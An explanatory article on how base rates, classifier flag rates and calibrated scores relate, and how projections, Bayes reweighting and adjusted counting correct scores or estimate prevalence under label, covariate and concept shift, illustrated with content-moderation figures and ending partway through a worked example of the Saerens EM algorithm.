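# Constraining AI Outputs to Match Assumed Base Rates

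## Base rates, output rates and the ways data change

AI systems such as classifiers and chatbots answer one case at a time, and their answers add up to rates. A spam filter blocks some share of all mail, and a chatbot refuses some share of all requests. Operators sometimes fix that share in advance, for example by setting a system to flag 1% of posts or to label half of a batch of examples true, often because they believe that this share of cases really belongs to the class. This requirement is called a *marginal constraint* because it governs the overall distribution of outputs without determining which case gets which output. It can correct a system whose outputs no longer match the true rates, but it can also cause errors the system would not otherwise have made.

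Suppose a content moderation system receives 10,000 posts in a day, and 100 of them break the rules. The *base rate*, or prevalence, of violations is 1%. A classifier gives each post a *score*, its estimate of the probability that the post breaks the rules, and flags every post that scores above a *threshold*. Suppose it flags 90 of the 100 violating posts (a true positive rate of 90%) and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones (a false positive rate of 5%). It has then flagged 585 posts, so the *output rate*, in this case the flag rate, is 5.85%.

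*Recall* is the share of violating posts that the classifier flags, so it equals the true positive rate, 90%. *Precision* is the share of flags that are right, which here is 90 out of 585, or about 15%. Raising the threshold usually increases precision but lowers recall. Precision is so low here because harmless posts outnumber violating ones 99 to 1, so 5% of the harmless posts is more than 90% of the violating ones. To reach a precision of 90% with the same recall, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%. Large platforms report precision at that level for the content they take down. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, but these figures don't show how many violations stayed up.

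Accuracy, the share of all posts that a classifier labels correctly, is a poor measure of its performance when violations are rare. A program that flagged nothing would label about 99% of posts correctly, compared with about 95% for the classifier in the example. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, pointed out this problem in an EU law that requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. They built a crude keyword filter and ran it on 1.7 million news comments, 5.9% of them toxic. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, but it found only a third of the toxic comments.

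### Why the flag rate is not the base rate

One identity connects the quantities in the example:

flag rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

With the numbers above, the share of posts flagged is 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0585. The identity holds because every flagged post either breaks the rules or doesn't.

A flag rate can change even if the model doesn't. If 200 of the 10,000 posts break the rules instead of 100, and the posts are otherwise like those before, the same classifier at the same threshold flags 670, and its precision rises to 27%. Violations have doubled, but flags have risen by only about 15%, because most flagged posts are harmless. If no posts broke the rules, the classifier would still flag 500 a day.

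A good classifier's flag rate also doesn't have to equal the base rate. Damke and Hüllermeier (2026) point out in *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification under Structural Covariate Shift* that the number of positive predictions matches the true number of positives when false positives and false negatives cancel. In the example, there are 495 false positives and 10 misses, and the two would balance only if a third of all posts broke the rules. The keyword filter of Wei and colleagues missed about 67,000 comments and wrongly removed about 24,000, so its output rate was about 3.4%, below the base rate of 5.9%.

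A match between the output rate and the base rate is also weak evidence that a program is accurate. A program that flags 100 of the 10,000 posts at random matches the base rate exactly, but on average only one of its flags is correct.

A count of takedowns is hard to interpret from outside the platform for the same reason. Wei and colleagues note that when a platform removes more hate speech than it did the year before, users may be posting more of it, the platform may be moderating harder, or its policy may have changed.

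### Calibrated scores

If the scores are *calibrated*, they carry more information about the base rate than the flags do. Scores are calibrated when 80% of all posts with a score of 0.8 break the rules, and likewise for every other score.

The average score of a calibrated classifier equals the base rate. If we group the posts by score, a group of *n* posts with score *s* contains *n* × *s* violations, which is also the sum of the scores in that group. The sum of all scores therefore equals the total number of violations. Dividing both totals by the number of posts gives the average score and the base rate.

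A different classifier gives 50 of the same 10,000 posts a score of 0.8, 200 a score of 0.2, 2,000 a score of 0.01, and the rest a score of zero. If it is calibrated, those groups contain 40, 40, 20 and 0 violations, 100 in total, and the average score equals the base rate of 0.01. With these same calibrated scores, a threshold of 0.5 flags 50 posts, which is half the base rate, and a threshold of 0.1 flags 250, which is two and a half times the base rate.

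Researchers use this property to measure how common something is. *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)* (2021) estimates how much of the talk in each Reddit community was political by averaging a classifier's calibrated outputs. Calibration is essential. In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) warn against counting the items above a threshold or adding up raw scores as if they were probabilities, because the scores from off-the-shelf classifiers often aren't probabilities.

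Many guard models, the classifiers that screen chatbot traffic, are poorly calibrated. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them on twelve datasets, using a standard measure of the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The best model's gap was 14.4 percentage points on user prompts, and most errors were toward overconfidence. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) later reported smaller gaps in *Safety Reconstructed*, with 8.75 points for their own guard model and 13.84 for Qwen3Guard, a competitor.

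Miscalibration directly affects output rates. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two models of heart-disease risk that ranked patients about equally well. When the threshold for treatment was a 20% risk over ten years, one model selected 110 of every 1,000 men and the other selected 206, because the second model overestimated everybody's risk.

A calibrated classifier can still be useless. One that gives all 10,000 posts a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell them apart. Calibration is also specific to a population. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, observe that a classifier cannot in general be calibrated for two sets of data with different base rates. In the example, if violations double but look the same as before, the group with a score of 0.8 will contain about 80 violating posts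 and still about 10 harmless ones, so the right score for those posts becomes 0.89.

### Three kinds of change

Whether an assumed rate helps after the data change depends on what changed. The literature distinguishes three cases, under a confusing variety of names.

*Label shift*, or prior shift, is a change in the base rate while the cases within each class look the same. On Facebook, Meta measured a rise in violent and graphic content from 0.15–0.16% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, "due to real world events". This is label shift to the extent that the new violent posts resemble the old ones. If they do, the true and false positive rates do not change, and the new flag rate can be calculated from the identity.

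*Covariate shift* is a change in the mix of inputs, while the right label for any given input stays the same. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examines it in detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a chatbot past its safety rules. Developers typically choose a detector's threshold on a curated set of harmless prompts to keep false positives within a set limit. Real users write differently from the curated prompts, so the same threshold can produce a quite different false positive rate. The base rate stays the same if only the style of the harmless prompts changes, but it rises if the new traffic comes from a community with more violations.

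*Concept shift* is a change in the correct label for a given input. In moderation, it happens whenever someone rewrites a rule. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced a revised definition of "Violence Inducing Entities" and said that the company would remove QAnon and Antifa content when it came with signals of a threat. After such a revision, the correct decision on a post can change even if the post stays the same. The base rate usually changes too, but it can stay the same if the new rule newly forbids as many posts as it newly allows.

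So only label shift changes the base rate by definition. The table shows the effect of each kind of change on the original 10,000 posts, with the classifier and its threshold unchanged. The covariate shift here makes harmless posts look more suspicious, and the concept shift narrows the rule to permit half of what it used to forbid.

| | Base rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Flags | Precision |
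| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any change | 1% | 90% | 5% | 585 | 15% |
| Label shift | 2% | 90% | 5% | 670 | 27% |
| Covariate shift | 1% | 90% | 8% | 882 | 10% |
| Concept shift | 0.5% | 90% | 5.4% | 585 | 8% |

The largest increase in flags comes from the change that added no violations. Under the concept shift, the flag rate stays the same because the classifier receives the same posts, but half of its correct flags have become wrong. (This assumes that the classifier caught the newly permitted posts as often as the others.) An operator who watched only the flag rate would misread both situations. One who held it at 5.85% would suppress the harmless surge in the first case and notice nothing in the second. González and colleagues see no remedy for concept shift without further learning, possibly from newly labelled examples.

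Real changes often mix the three. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease developed on patients of whom 31% had the disease and validated on a group in Innsbruck of whom 44% had it. Under pure label shift, the model should have underestimated risk in the Innsbruck group, but it overestimated it. A correction that assumed label shift would have raised the estimates further and made the error worse, even with the correct base rate.

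### Where an assumed rate acts and where it comes from

A rate can be imposed on decisions, on the targets a model trains on, or on the content a model generates.

An operator who lowers a threshold until the system flags 1% of posts imposes a rate on its decisions. Sometimes the decision rule itself contains a rate that nobody chose for the traffic at hand. The guard model of Lek and colleagues picks whichever label, "unsafe" or "safe", fits a text better. As they state, this assumes equal base rates for the two classes. If only 1% of texts are unsafe, a text would have to fit "unsafe" 99 times better than "safe" to have an even chance of being unsafe.

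Developers often change the mix of examples in training data. Only 3.6% of the training pairs in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) were harmful, and ordinary training worked poorly, so the researchers resampled the data until 20% were harmful. The mix can affect how the model behaves. *TWGuard* (2026) compares two versions of a guard model for Taiwanese content, one trained on data with the natural 7.2% share of unsafe examples and the other on a balanced set. The version trained on the natural share had higher precision, fewer false positives and slightly lower recall.

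Generated content is different because no true label exists before the model writes the text. A developer who asks a language model for 1,000 practice posts, half of them abusive, misclassifies nothing, but the posts may not resemble the traffic they are supposed to represent.

The assumed base rate may come from an older dataset or another setting, from measurement, or from policy. Rates from older datasets or other settings can be badly misleading. For example, Wu and Resnick estimated that 12.93% of comments on news topics were toxic on YouTube in 2022, 9.39% on Twitter and 7.75% on Reddit.

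Measuring a base rate means drawing a fresh sample and labelling it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this daily. Pinterest counts views rather than posts, so a violating image that a million people see counts a million times as much as one that a single person sees. A base rate in views is therefore not directly comparable with a flag rate in posts. The language model that labels the sample also makes mistakes, so the identity applies to it as it does to any classifier. At a base rate of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the measured violations false. Changes in human labelling can also shift the measured rate. Measured nudity on Instagram went from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes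 in how it trained its reviewers and organised their work.

A policy rate is a limit or goal that somebody chose. For example, reviewers may have capacity for 200 posts a day, or a company may accept wrong flags on 1% of harmless prompts. New data can refute a claim that 1% of posts break the rules, but not a choice of this kind. When the data change, a factual rate should change with them, while a policy rate can stay the same and the number of missed violations or wrongly flagged harmless posts will change instead.

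Base rates and output rates can move in opposite directions. After Meta loosened its moderation policies in 2025, the company took down less content overall while the share of violent content on Facebook rose, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Using a figure for one rate as if it were the other causes confusion. If a platform wants to reduce violations to 0.1% of posts and sets its classifier to flag 0.1% of posts, the flagged share will match the target on the first day, whatever users are posting.

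## What a rate constraint does to individual decisions

A target rate fixes the total of the scores but not how that total is divided among individual cases. Suppose a classifier's scores for 10,000 posts add up to 100 expected violations, and an operator who believes 2% of posts break the rules wants them to add up to 200. The operator could raise only the scores that are already high, raise every score by the same amount, or do something in between. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, studies this problem for banks that know roughly what share of borrowers will default but not which ones, and points out that it has no unique solution. A common choice is to change the original scores as little as possible.

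### The smallest change that meets a target

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far a prediction has moved. If a post's score goes from *p* to *q*, the divergence is

*q* × log(*q* / *p*) + (1 − *q*) × log((1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*))

The penalty is zero if the score doesn't change, and it is larger for changes near 0 and 1 than for equal changes in the middle. The penalty for moving a score from 0.01 to 0.11 is about eight times the penalty for moving it from 0.50 to 0.60.

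The task is to find new scores that average to the target and keep the sum of these divergences as small as possible. At the best solution, it must be impossible to lower the sum by raising one post's score slightly and lowering another's by the same amount. The divergence must therefore be rising at the same rate for every post. That rate, the derivative with respect to *q*, is

log(*q* / (1 − *q*)) − log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

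which is the change in the post's log-odds. So the smallest change adds one constant to the log-odds of every post or, equivalently, multiplies all the odds by one factor. Mathematicians call the result a projection, because it is the nearest set of scores that satisfies the constraint.

*Recalibration of Predictive Models as Approximate Probabilistic Updates* (Rosenman and Olivella, 2021) proves this for election data. American campaigns estimate how likely each voter is to have supported their party, and after the election they adjust the estimates to add up to the official count. The adjustment, which campaign workers call the "logit shift", adds the same constant to the log-odds of every estimate. A larger constant raises every estimate, so only one constant matches the count, and a computer can find it quickly by trial and error. If the estimates come from a logistic regression, the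 adjustment changes only the model's intercept.

With more than two classes, the solution multiplies each class probability by a weight that is the same for every case, then divides by the sum so that each case's probabilities add up to one. Heiser, Allikivi and Kull find these class weights by convex optimisation in *Shift Happens* (2021). The Sinkhorn algorithm, which rescales the rows and columns of the probability matrix in turn, gives the same answer.

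With two classes, this is equivalent to moving the threshold. If every post's log-odds falls by the same amount, the posts whose new score exceeds 0.5 are those whose old score exceeded some higher number. An operator who only needs yes-or-no decisions can leave the scores alone and change the threshold.

### Reweighting by Bayes' rule

Under label shift there is a better reason than closeness for adjusting scores in this way. A correct score combines the base rate with the evidence in the post itself, and Bayes' rule separates the two:

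odds that the post breaks the rules = odds at the base rate × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more common such a post is among violating posts than among harmless ones. Label shift leaves this ratio unchanged by definition, so the correction only has to replace the old base rate with the new one. Elkan (2001) observed in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that the correction doesn't require knowing how common a given post is within either class. The ratio is enough, and we can calculate it from the old score and the old base rate. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) uses the same decomposition when it subtracts the log-odds of a reference rate from the log-odds of a score.

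For any number of classes, the rule is

new probability ∝ old probability × new base rate / old base rate

where ∝ means that the results still need dividing by their sum. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive it for classifiers whose training data have a different mix of classes from the real world.

Suppose half of a classifier's training posts broke the rules, but only 10% of posts do in actual use. If a post has a score of 0.80, its weight for "violating" is 0.80 × 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.16, and its weight for "harmless" is 0.20 × 0.90 / 0.50 = 0.36. The corrected score is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36), or about 0.31, so a post that looked very likely to break the rules is probably harmless.

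The correction divides each post's odds by 9, so this post's odds fall from 4 to 4/9. A corrected score of 0.5 means odds of 1, which were odds of 9 before the correction, or an old score of 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 on the corrected scores is therefore the same as a threshold of 0.9 on the old ones, and posts with old scores between 0.5 and 0.9 are no longer flagged.

Elkan proved a matching result about training data. Multiplying the number of harmless examples by 9 makes a learning method with a built-in threshold of 0.5 behave as if its threshold were 0.9. If half the original examples are violations, this lowers their share to 10%. Elkan still advised against rebalancing because it had little effect on the Bayesian and decision-tree methods of the time. He recommended training on the data as they are and using the predicted probabilities to make decisions.

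Saerens and colleagues tested the correction on artificial data. They trained a small neural network on 500 cases of each class and applied it to test sets with base rates from 10% to 90%. At a base rate of 10%, correcting with the true rate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%, removing about two-fifths of the errors. At 90%, it raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.0%. Between 40% and 60%, it made almost no difference.

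### When the two corrections agree

The projection needs only a target rate, while Bayes reweighting also needs the old base rate and an assumption about what changed. The two methods give the same scores if the old scores were calibrated, only the base rates changed, and the target is the true new base rate.

The argument is short. Under these conditions, Bayes reweighting produces calibrated scores for the new data, and calibrated scores average to the base rate, so the reweighted scores meet the target. They also have the form of the projection, with one weight per class. Only one set of scores has that form and meets the target, so the two must be the same. (In a finite sample the match is approximate, because the actual share of violations varies a little around the base rate.)

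The calibrated classifier from the previous section can serve as a test. It gave 50 posts a score of 0.8, 200 a score of 0.2, 2,000 a score of 0.01 and the rest a score of zero, for a base rate of 1%. The table shows three ways the data could then change.

- **Label shift:** violations double and look the same as before.
- **Covariate shift:** twice as many posts arrive in each of the three suspicious groups, and the right score for any given post stays the same.
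- **Concept shift:** a new rule permits all the violations in the top group and changes nothing else.

Each cell gives the scores for the three groups in order.

| Change | New base rate | Right scores | Bayes reweighting | Projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label shift | 2% | 0.89, 0.34, 0.02 | 0.89, 0.34, 0.02 | 0.89, 0.34, 0.02 |
| Covariate shift | 2% | 0.80, 0.20, 0.01 | 0.89, 0.34, 0.02 | 0.80, 0.20, 0.01 |
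| Concept shift | 0.6% | 0, 0.20, 0.01 | 0.71, 0.13, 0.006 | 0.63, 0.10, 0.004 |

Bayes reweighting fails under covariate shift because it assumes that posts within each class look as they did before. *Class Probability Matching Using Kernel Methods for Label Shift Adaptation* (Wen, Betken and Hang, 2023) uses the ratio between how common each combination of input and label is before and after the change. Under label shift, this ratio depends only on the label, so one weight per class is enough. Under covariate shift, it depends only on the input, so the probability of a label given the input stays the same and needs no correction. The old scores in the example already average 2%, so reweighting them counts the rise in violations twice and pushes the average to 3%.

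The projection does no harm in that row because the scores already meet the target, so the constant is zero. This depends on the target being right and the scores being right for each kind of post. An operator who held the average at the old 1% would lower correct scores.

Under concept shift, even the right target doesn't help much. The relation between posts and labels has changed for only one group, and a single constant cannot correct for that. The projection matches the average exactly, but all three scores are wrong. With a threshold of 0.5, it still flags the 50 posts in the top group, though none of them now breaks a rule.

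Heiser and colleagues nevertheless prove a guarantee that covers all three rows. If the imposed shares exactly match the shares in the data, the projection never increases the total log-loss, whatever kind of shift occurred. Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a prediction gave to the true class. For each post, the projection changes the log-probability of the true class by the log of that class's weight minus the log of the normalising sum. Summed over all posts, the change depends on the true labels only through the number of posts in each class, and the new scores have those same class totals. The total loss therefore falls by exactly the KL divergence between the new scores and the old ones, which is never negative.

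In the concept-shift row, the total loss falls by about 5% because the gain on the 50 posts whose scores were badly wrong outweighs the damage to 2,200 posts whose scores were right. The guarantee covers the total loss but doesn't cover the loss on any particular post. It also doesn't hold for every measure, since the projection can increase the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between predictions and outcomes. The adjustment that does have a guarantee for the Brier score adds a constant to the probabilities themselves, which can make some of them negative.

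Calibration matters as much as the type of shift. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) notes that neural networks tend to be overconfident. Suppose the post with a true probability of 0.80 had received a score of 0.99. Dividing its odds by 9 would give a corrected score of 0.92 instead of the correct 0.31. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) found that a popular calibration method, which only makes all predictions more or less extreme, often left the average scores systematically wrong. The best results came from methods that also add an offset for each class.

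Tasche shows what can happen when a target is right but label shift doesn't hold. In a constructed example, a model grades borrowers on a 17-step scale, the default rate rises from 1% to 5%, and no mixture of the old defaulters and non-defaulters fits the new distribution of grades. Bayes reweighting gives an average of 6% instead of 5%. The projection gives 5%, but it implies that the model now ranks borrowers better, although nothing has happened to improve it. Before the change, a random defaulter had an 80% chance of ranking as riskier than a random non-defaulter (a measure known as the AUC). If the projected scores were right, that chance would now be 93%. Tasche prefers methods that keep the AUC near 80%, some of which stretch or compress the log-odds as well as shifting them. Banks use such scores to work out how much capital to hold, and the steeper scores can understate the amount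 needed.

### Matching average scores and matching counts

So far the constraint has applied to the average score. Many operators instead require the system to flag a fixed number of posts, here exactly 100. Researchers sometimes call the first constraint soft matching and the second hard matching. With two classes, hard matching means flagging the 100 posts with the highest scores.

*OTTER* (Shin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applies hard matching to models that classify images and text without training on the task. The method finds the assignment with the best total log score among those that give each class its required share. In the paper's smallest example, a model gives two cases probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 of belonging to class 1, so without the constraint it puts both in class 2. If half of the cases must belong to class 1, the method assigns the 0.4 case to class 1, which is correct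 in the example.

The strength of this inference depends on what the operator knows. If exactly one of the two cases belongs to class 1, and the scores are right and independent, the probability that it is the case scored 0.4 is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or 86%. The projection to an average of one half gives 71%, because it requires only that the two probabilities average one half, not that exactly one case belongs to class 1. The difference shrinks quickly as the number of cases grows. In simulations with 1,000 cases, Rosenman and Olivella found typical gaps of less than 0.0005 between the logit shift and the exact probabilities. If the base rate is 50% only in the wider population, both cases may well belong to class 2, in which case a forced split misclassifies one of them.

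If the number of flags must equal the number of violations, there will be as many false positives as misses, which is the balance Damke and Hüllermeier described. Precision will also equal recall, because both divide the number of correct flags by the same total.

This balance may sound desirable, but there is no general reason to want it. The right number of flags depends on how harmful each error is. Flagging a post with probability *p* of breaking the rules risks a false positive with probability 1 − *p*, and leaving it up risks a miss with probability *p*. Elkan shows that the expected cost is lowest if the system flags every post for which

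*p* ≥ cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss)

(assuming that correct decisions cost nothing). The base rate does not appear in this formula, because a calibrated score already contains it.

The table shows the results of applying the rule to the calibrated classifier before any change, when 100 of the 10,000 posts are violations. The last three columns give the weighted total of errors, with the less serious type of error weighted 1.

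| Posts flagged | False positives | Misses | Equal costs | A miss costs 10 | A false positive costs 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 50 | 10 | 60 | 70 | 610 | 160 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 550 | 550 |
| 250 | 170 | 20 | 190 | 370 | 1,720 |

Flagging 100 posts is never the best option, however false flags and missed violations are weighted, even though exactly 100 posts are violations. It produces as many errors as flagging nothing, so it is no better when both kinds of error count equally. To fill the quota, the system has to flag 50 posts with a score of 0.2, four out of five of which are harmless.

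Costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of credit card purchases, refusing a fraudulent purchase is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a purchase earns the bank 2% of the amount if it is legitimate and loses the whole amount if it is fraudulent. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 purchase once the probability of fraud passes about 4%, but a $100 purchase only once it passes about 15%. A rule that the number of refusals must equal the number of frauds would not account for this difference.

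Shin and colleagues prove that hard matching recovers the best possible decisions under label shift. This is compatible with the table because the proof assumes that the imposed counts are the ones the best decisions would produce. With equal costs, that count is 50 in the example, not 100. The two counts are close when a model separates the classes well and diverge when many cases are doubtful.

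### A floor on the error rate

A wrong target for the number of flags causes errors that no model can avoid. Subtracting violations from flags cancels the correct flags and leaves

flags − violations = false positives − misses

The difference between two numbers that aren't negative is never larger than their sum, and here the sum is the total number of errors. Dividing by the number of posts gives

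error rate ≥ | output rate − base rate |

If 100 of 10,000 posts break the rules and the system must flag 500, at least 400 of its decisions will be wrong. A perfect model would flag all the violations and 400 harmless posts, and a model that misses any violations would make more errors.

With several classes, the floor on the error rate is the *total variation distance* between the imposed shares and the true ones, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose the true shares of three classes are 70%, 20% and 10%, and the system must assign 50%, 25% and 25%. The differences are 20, 5 and 15 points, so the floor is 20%. The proof uses only the classes that receive too many cases. Out of 100 cases, the third class has 10 true members but receives 25, so at least 15 of those are wrong. The second has 20 but receives 25, so at least 5 are wrong. Each case receives only one label,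 so these errors don't overlap, and the total is at least 20.

A soft constraint has a weaker effect. If the scores average 5% and the base rate is 1%, the average distance between a score and the truth (counting a violation as 1 and a harmless post as 0) is at least 4 percentage points. This doesn't force any particular decision to be wrong, because the operator can still set the threshold.

Shin and colleagues tested the effect of wrong shares using photographs of 37 breeds of cats and dogs. With no constraint, a general image model classified 83.8% of the photographs correctly. Hard matching to the true shares raised this to 88.8%, but when the researchers estimated the shares with the help of ten labelled examples per breed, accuracy fell to 71.4%. In their simulations, imprecise shares still helped when the base rates had changed a lot, because the unadjusted model then performed poorly.

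A floor of zero does not guarantee accuracy, because the program that flags 100 posts at random has a floor of zero and still makes about 198 errors.

### What happens to the ranking

Adding the same constant to every log-odds doesn't change the order of the posts, so the AUC measured against the true labels stays the same. A two-class constraint determines how many of the top-ranked posts are flagged, but it cannot move a violating post above a harmless one that the model ranked higher. Rosenman and Olivella likewise point out that the original voter model must already separate the two parties' supporters well. They add that the logit shift could not directly reflect the Democrats' weak result among Hispanic voters in 2020, since that would require a different adjustment for one group.

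A constraint can make a poor ranking look much better than it is. Shin and colleagues used CivilComments, a dataset of online comments in which the larger class outnumbers the smaller by about 8 to 1. Hard matching to the true shares raised a model's accuracy on it from 48.4% to 81.4%. But assigning labels at random in the same proportions would give about 80.7%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the rate. Putting every comment in the larger class would give 89%. Only about 14% of the comments the model assigned to the smaller class can have belonged there, compared with 11% for a random draw. On another of their datasets, which concerns gender, accuracy rose from 84.1% to 91.9%, while random labels in the right proportions would have reached only about 76%. The model evidently ranked those texts well but had set the cutoff between classes in the wrong place.

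With three or more classes, a constraint can move one class past several others. Suppose a post has probabilities of 0.5 for "harmless", 0.3 for "spam" and 0.2 for "hate speech", and the constraint triples the weight of hate speech. After normalising, the probabilities are 0.36, 0.21 and 0.43, so hate speech moves from last place to first. The same weights apply to every post, but a post's label changes only if the probabilities of its classes were close enough to begin with. Matching the shares could correct the labels of individual pet photographs in this way because the model predicted certain breeds too often, and in doubtful cases the right breed was often a close second.

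The constraint can also change how posts rank within one class. For example, one post might have probabilities of 0.4 for hate speech and 0.6 for spam, and another 0.3 for hate speech and 0.7 for harmless. If the constraint multiplies the weight of spam by 4, the probability of hate speech falls to 0.14 for the first post and stays at 0.3 for the second. A moderator who reviews posts in order of their hate-speech score would now see them in the opposite order, although neither the posts nor the weight for hate speech has changed. Posts are sure to keep their order only when ranked by the odds between two given classes, because the constraint multiplies those odds by the same factor for every post.

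## Estimating the base rate after the data have changed

The corrections in the previous section need a target rate, and the old base rate may no longer be right once the data have changed. An operator can estimate the new rate by running the existing classifier on new, unlabelled posts and working backwards from its outputs, but this depends on an assumption about what changed. The operator can instead label a sample of the new posts, which takes more work but doesn't require that assumption.

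The first task is *quantification*, which means estimating how common each class is in a set of unlabelled cases rather than labelling each case. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) gives a medical example. A virus is evolving resistance to an antibody treatment, and health officials want to know what share of current infections are resistant. They cannot afford to test every sample in a laboratory, but they can sequence many samples and have a model predict resistance from the sequences. The officials only need the overall share, so wrong predictions for individual samples do little harm if someone can correct the total.

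### Correcting a count

The obvious way to estimate the new base rate is to use the share of items the classifier flags, a method known as "classify and count". This estimate is biased because false positives and misses rarely cancel out. The moderation classifier from the first section has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, so the method overestimates violations when fewer than a third of posts break the rules and underestimates them when more do. It also understates changes in the base rate, since each extra percentage point of violations raises the flag rate by only 0.85 points.

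The identity that connects the flag rate to the base rate also provides the correction. Solving it for the base rate gives

base rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose the classifier flags 8% of this week's posts, and that it would flag 5% if no posts broke a rule and 90% if all of them did. The estimated base rate is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 3.5%. The numerator subtracts the flags that would occur even if nobody broke a rule. The denominator is how much the flag rate would rise if the share of violations went from 0% to 100%.

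This method is called adjusted counting. Under label shift the true and false positive rates stay the same, so an operator can measure them on old labelled posts and apply them to new ones. Damke and Hüllermeier cite a proof that the resulting estimate is unbiased under label shift.

The estimate is very sensitive to the false positive rate when violations are rare. If that rate is really 6% rather than 5%, the same 8% flag rate implies a base rate of 2.4%, so the one-point error accounted for a third of the estimated violations. If it is 8%, the estimate is zero, and above 8% it is negative. The same error has little effect when violations are common. When 35% of posts break the rules, the classifier flags 34.75% of them, and using 6% instead of 5% changes the estimate from 35% to 34.2%.

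Measuring a false positive rate precisely enough to estimate the base rate takes many labels. With 500 labelled harmless posts, a measured rate of 5% has a margin of error of about two points, and the estimated base rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. Narrowing the margin to a tenth of a point would take about 180,000 such posts.

A stricter threshold can make the estimate less sensitive to error in the false positive rate. Suppose the base rate is 3.5% and the operator raises the threshold until the classifier catches 60% of violations and flags 0.5% of harmless posts. It then flags about 2.6% of all posts. If the false positive rate is really 0.6%, which is the same relative error as before, the estimate drops only to 3.3%. A threshold that misses too many violations for moderation may therefore be better for estimating the base rate.

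### Many classes at once

With more than two classes, the true and false positive rates become a *confusion matrix*, which records how often the system gives each label to cases of each true class. Here is one for a moderation system with three labels. Each column adds up to 100%.

| Label given | Harmless posts | Spam | Hate speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless | 90% | 10% | 20% |
| Spam | 6% | 85% | 10% |
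| Hate speech | 4% | 5% | 70% |

If 80% of posts are harmless, 15% are spam and 5% are hate speech, the system labels 0.80 × 4% + 0.15 × 5% + 0.05 × 70% = 7.45% of posts as hate speech. By the same calculation, it labels 74.5% as harmless and 18.05% as spam. An operator who sees only these three output rates can recover the true shares by writing one equation for each label, with the true shares as unknowns, and solving the equations together. *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) writes them as *q̃* = *Cq*, where *q̃* is the list of output rates, *C* is the confusion matrix and *q* is the list of true shares.

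In machine learning, this method is called black-box shift estimation because it requires only the system's answers, not knowledge of how the system produces them. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) describes it as a rediscovery of adjusted counting. Saerens and colleagues had already described it as the standard procedure in 2002, calling it the "confusion matrix method".

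The equations have a unique solution only if the system's answers distinguish the classes. If it gave spam and hate speech the same mix of labels, the output rates could not show how much of each there was. When the system distinguishes the classes poorly, small errors in the matrix become large errors in the answer. Even in the fairly easy example above, measuring the share of harmless posts labelled hate speech as 3% instead of 4% raises the estimate for hate speech from 5% to 6.2%. Kimura notes that operators often estimate each column from a few hundred examples at most, and that the problem is worst for rare classes. Kimura's remedy uses information from similar classes, such as cars and buses in a set of photographs, to improve the estimates for classes with few examples. The plain method can also return negative shares, which users normally set to zero.

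### The algorithm of Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker

Counting flags treats a post with a score of 0.51 like one with a score of 0.99. Saerens and colleagues proposed a method that uses the scores themselves. It is a case of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general statistical technique for problems in which some of the data, here the labels, are missing. It has four steps:

1. Take the old base rate as the first guess.
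2. Correct the original score of every new post by Bayes' rule, as if the guess were the new base rate.
3. Average the corrected scores. The average is the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose violations double from 1% to 2% of posts but look the same as before. The calibrated classifier from the earlier sections would then give about 90 of the next 10,000 posts a score of 0.8, 238 a score of 0.2, 2,000 a score of 0.01 and the rest a score of zero.

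In the first round, the guess is the old base rate, so the scores don't change. They add up to 90 × 0.8 + 238 × 0.2 + 2,000 × 0.01, or about 140 expected violations, which makes the next guess 1.40%.

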